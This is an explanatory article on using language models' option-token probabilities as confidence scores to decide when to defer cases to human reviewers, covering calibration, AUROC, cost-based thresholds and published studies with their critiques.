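# Option-token probabilities as a confidence signal for deferring to human overseers

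## How option probabilities could trigger a human review

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. When someone asks the model to choose from a fixed list of answers (A, B, C or D in an exam question, or "allow" or "block" for a post on a website), the computation that produces the choice also gives a probability to the token for each answer on the list. These are called option-token probabilities.

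Option probabilities take little extra computation to obtain, and they look like a confidence level, so a system could use them to decide when a human should review a case. It would act on the model's answer when that answer's probability is high and pass the case to a person when it is low, which is called deferral or escalation. Abstention is the wider term for the model giving no answer, whether or not a human then takes the case. The idea is older than today's language models. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a network that diagnoses disease and hands control to doctors when its confidence is low. Researchers disagree about whether option-token probabilities are good enough for this purpose, and much of the disagreement is about what a confidence score needs to do.

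### From logits to option probabilities

Before it has any probabilities, the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write it like this for a token y that follows a text x:

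P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x))

Here L is the logit, and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the tokens A, B, C and D logits of 3.30, 2.20, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 27, 9, 3 and 1. If the exponentials for the thousands of other tokens add up to 10, the total is 50, and the probabilities are .54 for A, .18 for B, .06 for C, .02 for D and .20 for everything else.

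That .20 is the chance that the model would start its reply with something other than an option letter, such as the "The" in "The answer is A". The usual remedy is to renormalize by dividing each option's probability by the sum for all the options. The sum here is .80, so the four probabilities become .675, .225, .075 and .025. Running the softmax over the four option logits alone gives the same result. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes picking single-token labels, ending the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", reading the log-probability of each label at the next position, and applying the softmax to those values only.

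Plaut and colleagues told chat models to reply with just a letter and a full stop. They searched each reply for the first such letter and recorded its probability under the full softmax, without renormalizing. About 87% of the replies began in the requested format.

The choice between raw and renormalized probabilities can greatly change the measured calibration error (defined below). In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran five small models on five benchmarks, with five versions of the prompt each, and computed the error both ways. The two results differed by .149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than .20 in about a quarter of the 125 combinations. In the most extreme case, a Mistral model classifying the sentiment of film reviews, renormalization alone reduced the error from .891 to .066. The shifts were largest where the prompt contained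 worked examples or asked for reasoning, since probability then tends to spread onto other tokens before the answer.

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the renormalized form for comparisons between papers, but renormalizing discards the probability on tokens other than the option letters. If a model puts .054, .018, .006 and .002 on the letters and .92 on other tokens, renormalizing gives the same four numbers as in the running example. A model about to reply "None of these" would look just as confident in A. A system that renormalizes should probably monitor the leftover probability too.

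The probability of an option longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it (Brom, 2026). Brom's paper, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, is about typed decision models, a class of products that appeared in 2026. These models take a list of options from the caller and directly return a distribution over those options, with no probability assigned to anything else.

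A review trigger based on option probabilities works only if the developer can see those probabilities. Plaut and colleagues could obtain probabilities but no logits for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and neither for its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Rounding can be nearly as limiting as withholding the probabilities. Jev, a typed decision model that customers can reach only through its vendor's interface, returns probabilities to two decimals. Brom found that about three quarters of its answers had a probability of exactly 1.00 on one option, so no threshold can tell those answers apart.

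### One number from four

A trigger needs a single score per case. The most common is the top-option probability, the largest of the option-token probabilities, which is .675 in the running example. Papers often call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Another candidate is the gap between the first two options, here .675 − .225 = .45. The third is the entropy, which takes all the options into account:

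H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options share it equally, so a high value means low confidence. The four terms of the running example are .383, .484, .280 and .133, which add up to about 1.28 bits.

These scores usually identify the same cases as doubtful, but they can rank cases differently. A question with .60 on A, .40 on B and nothing on C or D has a lower top-option probability (.60) and a smaller gap (.20) than the running example, so a trigger built on either score would send it to a person first. But its entropy is also lower, at .97 bits, so an entropy trigger would send the running example first. Brom proves that top-option probability and entropy always rank cases in the same order when there are two options, but can rank them differently when there are three or more.

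The word "confidence" on a vendor's interface may therefore mean several things. Laya, an open typed decision model in Brom's comparison, reports both the top-option probability, which would be .675 in the running example, and a version of entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would be .36. Jev reports the top-option probability rescaled so that an even split scores 0, which would give .57. Brom sets all thresholds on the top-option probability because calibration refers to that quantity.

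### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of all the answers given with confidence .8, 80% are right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If the model in the running example is calibrated, about two thirds of the answers with a score of .675 are right, but we still can't tell whether this particular A is one of them.

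Since few answers share the same score, researchers group them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with average confidence .95, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The other 40 have average confidence .65, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is .6 × .15 + .4 × 0 = .09. All of the error comes from the high-confidence bin, where a system would act without asking anyone, even though the overall ECE looks fairly low.

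The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Brom uses 15 bins of equal width, Karmakar and Chatterjee use 10, and Plaut and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of answers. Brom adds that small bins raise the ECE, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

Deferral also requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives .5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

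A confidence score can be badly calibrated and still rank every right answer above every wrong one. Plaut and colleagues describe a hypothetical model whose top-option probability is .9 on every right answer and .8 on every wrong one. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right. Confidence differs from accuracy by .1 for the answers at .9, which are all right, and by .8 for the answers at .8, which are all wrong. The ECE is .6 × .1 + .4 × .8 = .38, which is very poor. But the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of .85 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

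A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence helping to pick out cases for review. If it reports .7 on every question and is right 70% of the time, it has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of .5. For this reason, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, treat ECE as secondary and judge confidence scores mainly by how well they rank answers.

### Coverage and risk

AUROC summarizes the ranking over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Two quantities describe its performance at that threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a human, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage, as the full performance profile of a classifier that may abstain.

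In a made-up case, a model answers ten questions with top-option probabilities of .98, .96, .93, .90, .84, .77, .675, .60, .52 and .41. The seventh question is the running example. The answers at .90, .60 and .41 are wrong, and the rest are right.

| Threshold | Decided without a human | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .92 | 3 | 0 | .30 | 0 |
| .80 | 5 | 1 | .50 | .20 |
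| .65 | 7 | 1 | .70 | .14 |
| none | 10 | 3 | 1.00 | .30 |

The AUROC is 16/21, or about .76, because the right answer has the higher probability in 16 of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The confident mistake at .90 accounts for most of the other five pairs. To avoid it, the system must defer every answer below .92, including four that were right. Risk also doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from .65 to .80 sends two right answers to a person and catches no errors, so the error rate among the remaining answers goes up.

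The definitions work for any score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the same two formulas with a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes out. It also uses the same rule of answering when the score is above a threshold and deferring to a human when it is below.

### What an error costs and what a review costs

Which row of the table is preferable depends on costs. The classic treatment is Chow's (1970) pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, credited Chow with the result that the best policy is to reject a case whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold determined by the relative costs of error and rejection.

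The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be a calibrated confidence, E the cost of acting on a wrong answer and R the cost of a review. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it defers, it pays R. Deferring is cheaper when

(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E.

Brom proves that, if confidence is calibrated, no other rule based only on confidence has a lower expected loss. This simple model uses the same R for every case, and R must include any losses from reviewers' mistakes.

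In the running example, p is .675 if the renormalized score is calibrated. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, acting has an expected cost of .325 × 50 = $16.25, so the case should go to a person. At those prices, the system should act only if p is above .90. If an error costs only $12, the expected cost of acting falls to $3.90 and the system should go ahead. But using the raw probability of .54 raises that cost to $5.52, and the case should go to a person after all. At most one of the two probabilities can be calibrated, and the model's output doesn't show which.

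*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a confidence score falls. If the threshold is .8, scores of .88 and .96 lead to the same decision. Almost all the scores could therefore be inaccurate and still lead to the right decisions, as long as each one falls on the correct side of the threshold.

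The threshold formula assumes calibrated probabilities, so miscalibration can lead to a poor threshold even when every right answer gets a higher probability than every wrong one. Take the earlier model, which gives .9 to right answers and .8 to wrong ones, and suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 4. The formula sets the threshold at .75, so the system acts on all 100 answers, and the 40 errors cost 160. A threshold of .85 would have sent only the 40 wrong answers to review, at a cost of 40. If an error costs 20 instead, the formula sets the threshold at .95 and the system defers all 100 answers, at a cost of 100. A threshold of .85 would still have cost 40.

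*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) considers three goals: the lowest total penalty, the most coverage under a cap on risk, and the least risk at a given coverage. It proves that the best strategy for all three is to order the cases by expected loss, accept those below some cutoff and reject those above it. Cases exactly at the cutoff may need to be decided at random. A score that preserves this order is therefore enough, once the cutoff has been found.

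When p only ranks cases, the threshold has to come from labelled data, meaning cases whose right answers are already known. Researchers hold such cases back as a calibration set and use them to choose a threshold or correct the score. A simple method is to try each threshold and add up the penalties for reviews and errors. On the ten cases in the table, if a review counts as 1 and an error as 3, the four rows total 7, 8, 6 and 9, so .65 is the best threshold. If an error counts as 5, they total 7, 10, 8 and 15, and .92 is best.

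Plaut and colleagues chose thresholds this way, giving a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 or −2 for a wrong answer, then keeping the threshold that scored best on 20 randomly chosen questions. They found that 20 questions worked almost as well as half the dataset, but 10 were much worse. If the probabilities were calibrated, no labels would be needed, because the break-even points follow from the scoring. They are 1/2 when a wrong answer loses one point and 2/3 when it loses two. A threshold that does well on average doesn't guarantee that errors will stay below some rate. A statistical guarantee of that kind requires a method such as conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set.

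One threshold may not be enough, either. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A model that answers "allow" or "block" would then have one threshold for each word, but Brom notes that each threshold would be based on fewer labelled cases.

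### Where such a trigger would sit

In the simplest setting, a model answers questions or sorts incoming work, and a person is available to review it. Brom's examples are routing a customer's message to a department and checking whether a contract contains a termination clause. Messages the model is unsure about go to a clerk, and the rest are routed without review.

Developers also use language models to judge other models' outputs. The judge reads two replies and picks "1" or "2", and if the two probabilities are close, the pair could go to a human rater. In content moderation, the options are "allow" and "block", and doubtful posts go to moderators. Separate thresholds are useful here because wrongly allowing a post and wrongly blocking one do different harm to different people.

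A robot could use the same method if a language model picks its next step from a lettered menu of actions. When no letter is much more probable than the others, the robot would stop and ask a human. This is the hardest of the four settings to fit to the formulas above. Plaut and colleagues list multi-step decisions among the problems they did not address, since uncertainty has to be combined across successive responses as well as within each one.

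In each setting, the trigger can fail by letting the system act on a wrong answer that nobody sees, or by making a person spend time on an answer that was already right. Brom argues that statistics cannot settle which error is worse. That depends on the action that follows, and the people accountable for the process have to decide.

Researchers disagree about whether option-token probabilities are reliable enough to trigger a human review. Plaut and colleagues argue that chat models' probabilities, though miscalibrated, rank right answers above wrong ones well enough to act on. Others object that the probability of an option letter measures something other than correctness. Welch and colleagues, for instance, argue that it measures how well the answer fits the reasoning the model has just written. Some researchers would instead have the model state its confidence, or sample its answer several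 times and count how often the samples agree.

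## The view that the probabilities rank errors well enough to act on

The case for using option-token probabilities starts from Franc and colleagues' proof, which means that a system deciding what to defer only has to rank its cases by expected loss and find a cutoff. If all errors are equally bad, this is the same as ranking cases by their chance of error. Suppose a moderation team can check 200 of the 1,000 posts a model handles each day. It can check the 200 with the lowest top-option probabilities, and it doesn't matter whether those probabilities average .6 or .9.

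Producing the ordering also takes almost no extra computation, whereas sampling the answer ten times takes ten calls, and asking the model to state its confidence takes extra output or a second call. Because the method adds so little, it only has to find many more errors than spot checks on randomly chosen cases would, even if other methods find more.

A score can be useful for this purpose without behaving like a probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tests both whether models' confidence estimates obey the rules of probability and whether they are useful. Reasoning before answering and training on human feedback each made the estimates more useful but no more coherent. But the same paper found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. These are errors in the ranking itself, so defenders of the view can't dismiss them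 as a problem of scale.

### Fifteen chat models on five benchmarks

The main evidence for this view comes from Plaut and colleagues. The final version of their paper covers 15 chat models, including 13 open ones and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used five multiple-choice datasets. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. They took 6,000 questions from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer, and asked each model every question in two wordings, for a total of 642,210 prompts.

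The prompt asked for a letter followed by a full stop. If a reply didn't contain one, the researchers looked for a bare letter. In the 0.4% of cases where they found neither, they recorded a probability of zero and marked the answer wrong. The results were similar when they put five worked examples in the prompt, and when they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply instead of using the letter's probability alone.

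The models were poorly calibrated. Most gave probabilities above .95 even when only 60% of their answers were right. More accurate models were no better calibrated; the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −.07, indistinguishable from zero. Kadavath and colleagues had reported good calibration in 2022, but mainly for base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. A threshold set as if these probabilities were accurate would let many errors through.

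The ranking was much better, at least for the stronger models. Averaged over datasets and wordings, the AUROC was .842 for GPT-4o, .833 for Llama 3.1 70B and .817 for Llama 3.0 70B. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, got .525, which is barely better than guessing. Plaut and colleagues also tested whether each ranking could be due to chance, using a strict significance level of .0001 because they ran 280 tests. The top-option probability gave a significant result in 25 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and wording for the four Falcon and Llama 2 models, and in 107 of 110 for the other models.

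A signal can beat chance and still be too weak to act on, and its AUROC doesn't directly show how many errors it would catch. The estimates here are rough and assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. GPT-4o was right 86.6% of the time, with an AUROC of .842. Sending the least confident fifth of its answers to a person would catch about 62% of its errors and leave an error rate of about 6% among the rest, compared with 13.4% overall. Mixtral 8x7B had an AUROC of .602, and the same amount of review would catch about 27% of its errors, compared with 20% if the answers were picked at random. Whether the probabilities rank errors well enough to act on therefore depends heavily on the model.

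### Why the ranking was weak on WinoGrande

How well the probabilities rank errors also depends on the questions. Plaut and colleagues found much lower AUROCs on WinoGrande than on the other datasets, although accuracy was comparable. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) describes WinoGrande as an adversarial benchmark with two options per question. Both features probably contribute to the gap in AUROC, but the number of options can explain a lot of it alone.

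Suppose a model reliably answers some questions, guesses at random on the rest, and is always less confident when it guesses. Its confidence is then as informative as it can be. If it gets 70% of four-option questions right, it answers 60% reliably and guesses on 40%, with 10% right by luck and 30% wrong. Its confidence can't separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so the AUROC is (.60 + .10 × .5) / .70 = .93. With two options, the same accuracy means that it answers only 40% reliably and gets another 30% right by luck, so the AUROC falls to (.40 + .30 × .5) / .70 = .79.

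Comparable accuracy on WinoGrande therefore involves much more guessing. Scores in an October 2024 version of the paper by Plaut and colleagues imply that six of the 14 models it covered were within five percentage points of the 50% expected from chance. When nearly every answer is a guess, a confidence score has very little to rank. WinoGrande's adversarial design may make this worse, since it aims to remove the easy cues that would let a model answer some questions reliably.

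A moderation model that answers "allow" or "block" also has only two options, so a developer who has seen good AUROCs on four-option exams shouldn't expect equally good ones from it, even if its accuracy is the same.

### Abstaining with 20 labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested how useful the ranking was in practice by letting the models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold chosen on 20 labelled questions, using the scoring described earlier. The table shows points per 100 questions for seven of the models, without and with abstention.

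| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Score when an error costs 1 | Score when an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | .525 | −41.2 → −0.5 | −111.8 → −5.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1 | .597 | 34.2 → 34.2 | 1.3 → 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5 | .756 | 35.0 → 38.0 | 2.5 → 27.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | .602 | 38.1 → 38.7 | 7.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4 | .817 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 35.2 → 46.5 |
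| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | .833 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 42.5 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | .842 | 73.2 → 73.5 | 59.9 → 61.4 |

The best evidence for this view is the comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR. They were almost equally accurate and started with almost the same score when the penalty for errors was doubled. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities ranked its answers much better, and abstention raised its score to 27.9, compared with 4.7 for SOLAR.

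Falcon's very large improvement means much less, because even with a threshold it scored below 0, the score a model would get by abstaining on everything.

A good ranking of errors is useful only if the penalty for an error is high enough to make some answers worth withholding. Llama 3.0 70B gained nothing from abstaining when an error lost one point. With that penalty, abstaining helps only on answers that are more likely wrong than right, and a model with 78% accuracy has few groups of answers like that. When the penalty was doubled, abstaining helped on any answer with less than a two-thirds chance of being right, and the same model gained 11.3 points.

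GPT-4o had the best AUROC of all the models, but abstaining raised its score by only 1.5 points out of a possible 26.7 when errors were penalized double. Plaut and colleagues note that the more right answers a model gives, the more likely it is to abstain on one of them by accident. The small labelled set may also have limited the gain, since the threshold had to be set using 20 questions, which contain fewer than three errors on average at 86.6% accuracy. A larger gain was probably possible. In the October 2024 version of the paper, Plaut and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which was just as accurate overall, and its score on MMLU rose from 44.1 to 55.4.

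That version also gives abstention rates for each dataset, so we can work out what a reviewer would have received. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo got about 65 of every 100 questions right and 35 wrong. With the threshold, it abstained on 35, of which about 22 would have been wrong and 13 right. The error rate among the 65 it still answered was about 20%. The threshold therefore caught nearly two thirds of the errors, and a reviewer would have spent a bit more than a third of their time on answers that were already right. A remaining error rate of 20% is clearly too high for many jobs.

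### Confidence as a cause of abstention

The probabilities might correlate with correctness on exam questions but play no part in how the model handles uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase study used 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

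In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four numbered options. The researchers read the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 4 directly after the prompt's final "Answer:" and adjusted them by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax. They chose the constant using a separate set of 1,000 labelled questions. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which turns a split of .99 and .01 between two options into roughly .75 and .25. After scaling, the ECE was .046 and the AUROC was .90.

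Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling can't affect the AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidence values. This is true with two options, but not always with four. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the running example's top-option probability from .675 to about .48, while a question split .60 to .40 between two options only drops to .55. The model's confidence is now higher on the second question, although it was lower before scaling. The effect on the AUROC may well be small, but a developer should recompute it after rescaling.

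In the second phase the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option (they all had one) and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, wording and topic or the availability of relevant documents. Each extra .1 of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about .77. But confidence alone improved the fit by only about 11% over a baseline that predicts the same abstention rate for every question, so much of the behaviour had other causes.

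These correlations could have a hidden common cause. An obscure topic, for example, might lower the probabilities and separately make the model more inclined to abstain. To address this, the third phase changed the model's internal state while keeping the question fixed. Using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers averaged the internal activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. They then added the resulting vector to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model read new questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the real options and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned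 a given confidence into a decision.

This is good evidence that something in the model's internal state drives abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high and low confidence by the gap between the best real option and the abstention option (option 5). A vector built from that gap may partly encode a tendency to pick option 5, and adding or subtracting it would then change the abstention rate regardless of how likely the model was to be right. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because the quantity meant to explain abstention includes the probability of the abstention option.

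In the fourth phase, the models were given a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and told to abstain by choosing option 5 if their confidence was below it. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase. But the instruction that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that worked best.

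GPT-4o's figures suggest that it would be a mistake to rely on an "ask a human" option as the review trigger. When the model had to answer, it got 363 of the 1,000 questions wrong. When it could abstain, it answered 434 and got 134 of them wrong, so abstaining on more than half of the questions only lowered its error rate from 36% to 31%.

A threshold on the first-phase probabilities would have done much better. An AUROC of .90 means that a tenth of the 637 × 363 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, or about 23,100, are in the wrong order. If the system had kept the 434 most confident answers and w of them were wrong, 203 + w right answers would rank below them, putting at least w × (203 + w) pairs in the wrong order. So w could be at most 81, and the error rate at most 19%. This assumes that the AUROC holds for these particular questions, but the gap is wide enough that a somewhat lower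 AUROC would not change the conclusion.

Llama 3.1 70B also shows that a model can have informative probabilities even if it rarely abstains. Kumaran and colleagues dropped it from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Yet Plaut and colleagues had found that its probabilities ranked its answers almost as well as GPT-4o's, though on different datasets.

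### Whether ranking improves with capability

Plaut and colleagues found a correlation of .81 between accuracy and AUROC across their 15 models, and they expect the ranking to keep improving as models become more capable, even if calibration doesn't. If they are right, the case for this kind of trigger will get stronger with every generation of models.

Successive versions of *Softmax Probabilities (Mostly) Predict Large Language Model Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) give this view some support. The first version covered ten open models, and the six most accurate had average AUROCs between .60 and .69. The October 2024 version added Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, which were more accurate than any of the ten and had AUROCs of .817 and .855. GPT-4o then matched GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy of 86.6% with an AUROC of .842, so neither measure improved further.

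But the correlation comes almost entirely from the two ends of the range. Three models had accuracy below 45% and ranked their answers poorly, and three had accuracy above 75% and ranked them well. Among the nine models in between, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about −.2. Yi 34B, for example, was much more accurate than the smaller Yi 6B (70% against 53%) but ranked its answers slightly worse (.638 against .666). Accuracy therefore wouldn't help someone predict which of two mid-range models ranks its answers better.

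Part of the correlation may also be arithmetic. In the earlier example of a model that either answers reliably or guesses, the AUROC on four-option questions is .75 at 40% accuracy and .96 at 80%. The model's confidence separates guesses from reliable answers perfectly in both cases, and the AUROC rises only because lucky guesses make up a smaller share of the right answers. Plaut and colleagues interpret their correlation as a sign that the uncertainty information becomes more refined in stronger models. That may be true, but some of the increase would happen even if it weren't.

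Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the probabilities rank errors when the questions change. GPT-4o's probabilities ranked its answers better on the SimpleQA questions, where it was right only 63.7% of the time (AUROC .90), than on the five benchmarks, where it was right 86.6% of the time (AUROC .842). Some of SimpleQA's wrong options have nothing to do with the question, which may make it easier to tell a well-founded answer from a guess.

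Few measurements exist for newer models. Kumaran and colleagues report qualitatively similar abstention results for Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Next 80B. These are more recent than most of the models in the 15-model study, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither group tested a model that reasons at length before answering.

The forecast also concerns averages over benchmarks on which even the best model still made many mistakes. As accuracy rises, a larger share of the remaining errors could be ones the model makes with full confidence, such as repeating a false claim common in its training data, and a confidence threshold would miss those. The remaining errors would also be hard to study, because at 98% accuracy a developer would have to label 1,000 cases to find 20 of them.

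## The view that a letter's probability is not a belief about correctness

The AUROCs in the 15-model study show that option probabilities can help separate correct from incorrect answers on exam questions. Critics of the method question what those probabilities measure, which the AUROCs don't show. A language model's probability for the token A is the chance it assigns to the text continuing with A. This can equal the chance that A is right only if the model would reply with a letter, the list contains the right answer, and the letter stands for the option printed next to it.

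The probability a model gives an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the example of a model predicting the next toss of a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time. "Heads" is always the best answer, so a model trained to answer correctly should give it a probability of 1, even though it will be wrong on 30% of tosses. A model that only continues text the way people write it would instead give a probability that depends on how often people write "heads". Wagner and Abend therefore see the overconfidence of chat models as what training for correct answers should produce, and they think that researchers who report it as a calibration failure are making a category error.

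*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model had to complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn blindly from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. It gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the chance of drawing red is about 50%. A system with a threshold of 95% would have acted on that answer instead of deferring to a human.

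This is a good argument against reading the probability as a chance of being right, but a weaker one against using it to rank cases. A model that gave its best guess a probability of exactly 1 on every question would have an AUROC of .5. GPT-4o did much better than that in the study by Plaut and colleagues, so its probabilities must vary in a way that tracks correctness. Wagner and Abend mention that developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its pretrained distribution, which stops it from putting all its probability on one reply. This penalty may partly explain why the probabilities still track correctness. But their argument also casts some doubt on the forecast that ranking will improve with capability, because the differences that a threshold depends on could shrink if training came closer to its goal.

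### Replies that don't start with a letter

Suppose a model gives .09 to A, .01 to the other three letters together, and .90 to tokens that aren't option letters. Renormalizing over the letters gives .09/.10, or 90% confidence in A. This is a correct conditional probability, because A will be the letter in nine out of ten replies that start with an option letter. But only one reply in ten starts with one. If most of the .90 is on "I", the model may be about to write "I can't help with that". If it is on "The", the reply may be "The answer is A", and 90% could be quite reasonable.

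A large probability outside the options may not by itself be a reason to send a case to a human. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability between them. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, studied this problem and worked out when the probability left outside the options could change the model's choice. It can't if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In one example, "whirlpool bath" has .55 and "puddle" has .35, which leaves .10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would only be .45. In the running example, the leftover of .20 is also smaller than the gap of .36.

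For some chat models, deferring every case that fails the test would mean deferring almost everything. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most probable first token of Llama 3.1 8B was a valid option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. On all the others, a token outside the list was more probable than any letter, so the leftover had to exceed the gap. Yet taking the most probable letter gave the right answer 63.1% of the time. Most of the leftover probably came from the way the model opens its replies and had little to do with how hard the question was.

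The results of Wiegreffe and colleagues also suggest that the leftover depends mainly on format. On MMLU, showing models the options without the question raised the average probability on those options from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised that probability by only about 3 more percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12. Because these are averages, models may still make more mistakes under one fixed prompt on questions with an unusually large leftover, which a developer could check on a calibration set. The leftover makes sense as a review trigger if the format normally keeps it small. Which tokens hold it also matters, since a likely refusal deserves more attention than a likely "The".

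### A right answer that isn't on the list

Renormalized probabilities add up to 1 even if every option is wrong. Suppose a model has to send a customer's message to billing, delivery or returns, and the customer has written that a heater caught fire. A score of .85 for returns may only mean that returns is the closest of the three. A threshold on the top option would catch the problem if the model split its probability evenly when nothing fitted, but the model isn't guaranteed to do that. With the typed decision models in Brom's comparison, the caller also has no leftover probability outside the options to monitor.

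Adding an option such as "none of these", the obvious remedy, may itself change which option has the most probable letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to MMLU questions and kept the original options, so ideally few answers would have changed. But the option with the most probable letter changed on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested, and on about 25% for Mistral 7B. The written answers of the Llama 2 and Gemma models changed much less often.

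The results show that adding an option can change which of the original options the model chooses, so a developer who adds one should choose the threshold again. They don't show how the probabilities behave when the right answer is missing, because the researchers never removed it.

### A letter that doesn't stand for its option

The token "A" is also an English word. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that if a reply began "A possible answer could be C", a system that reads only the first token would record the wrong option. Models can also favour certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content.

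An example in the prompt can have the same effect. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave models a dummy question that ended with "Answer: C", then asked real survey questions with the options in random order. C was the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly. A high probability for C therefore mostly showed that the model was copying the example.

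### Letters and written answers in 2024

Xinpeng Wang was the lead author of both 2024 papers. For *My Answer is C*, the researchers tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled, and compared the most probable first letter with the option the model chose in its full reply. They used trained classifiers to read the replies, and the one for the survey questions agreed with human labels 99% of the time. *Look at the Text* reports the same comparison on MMLU for four models, including Gemma 7B.

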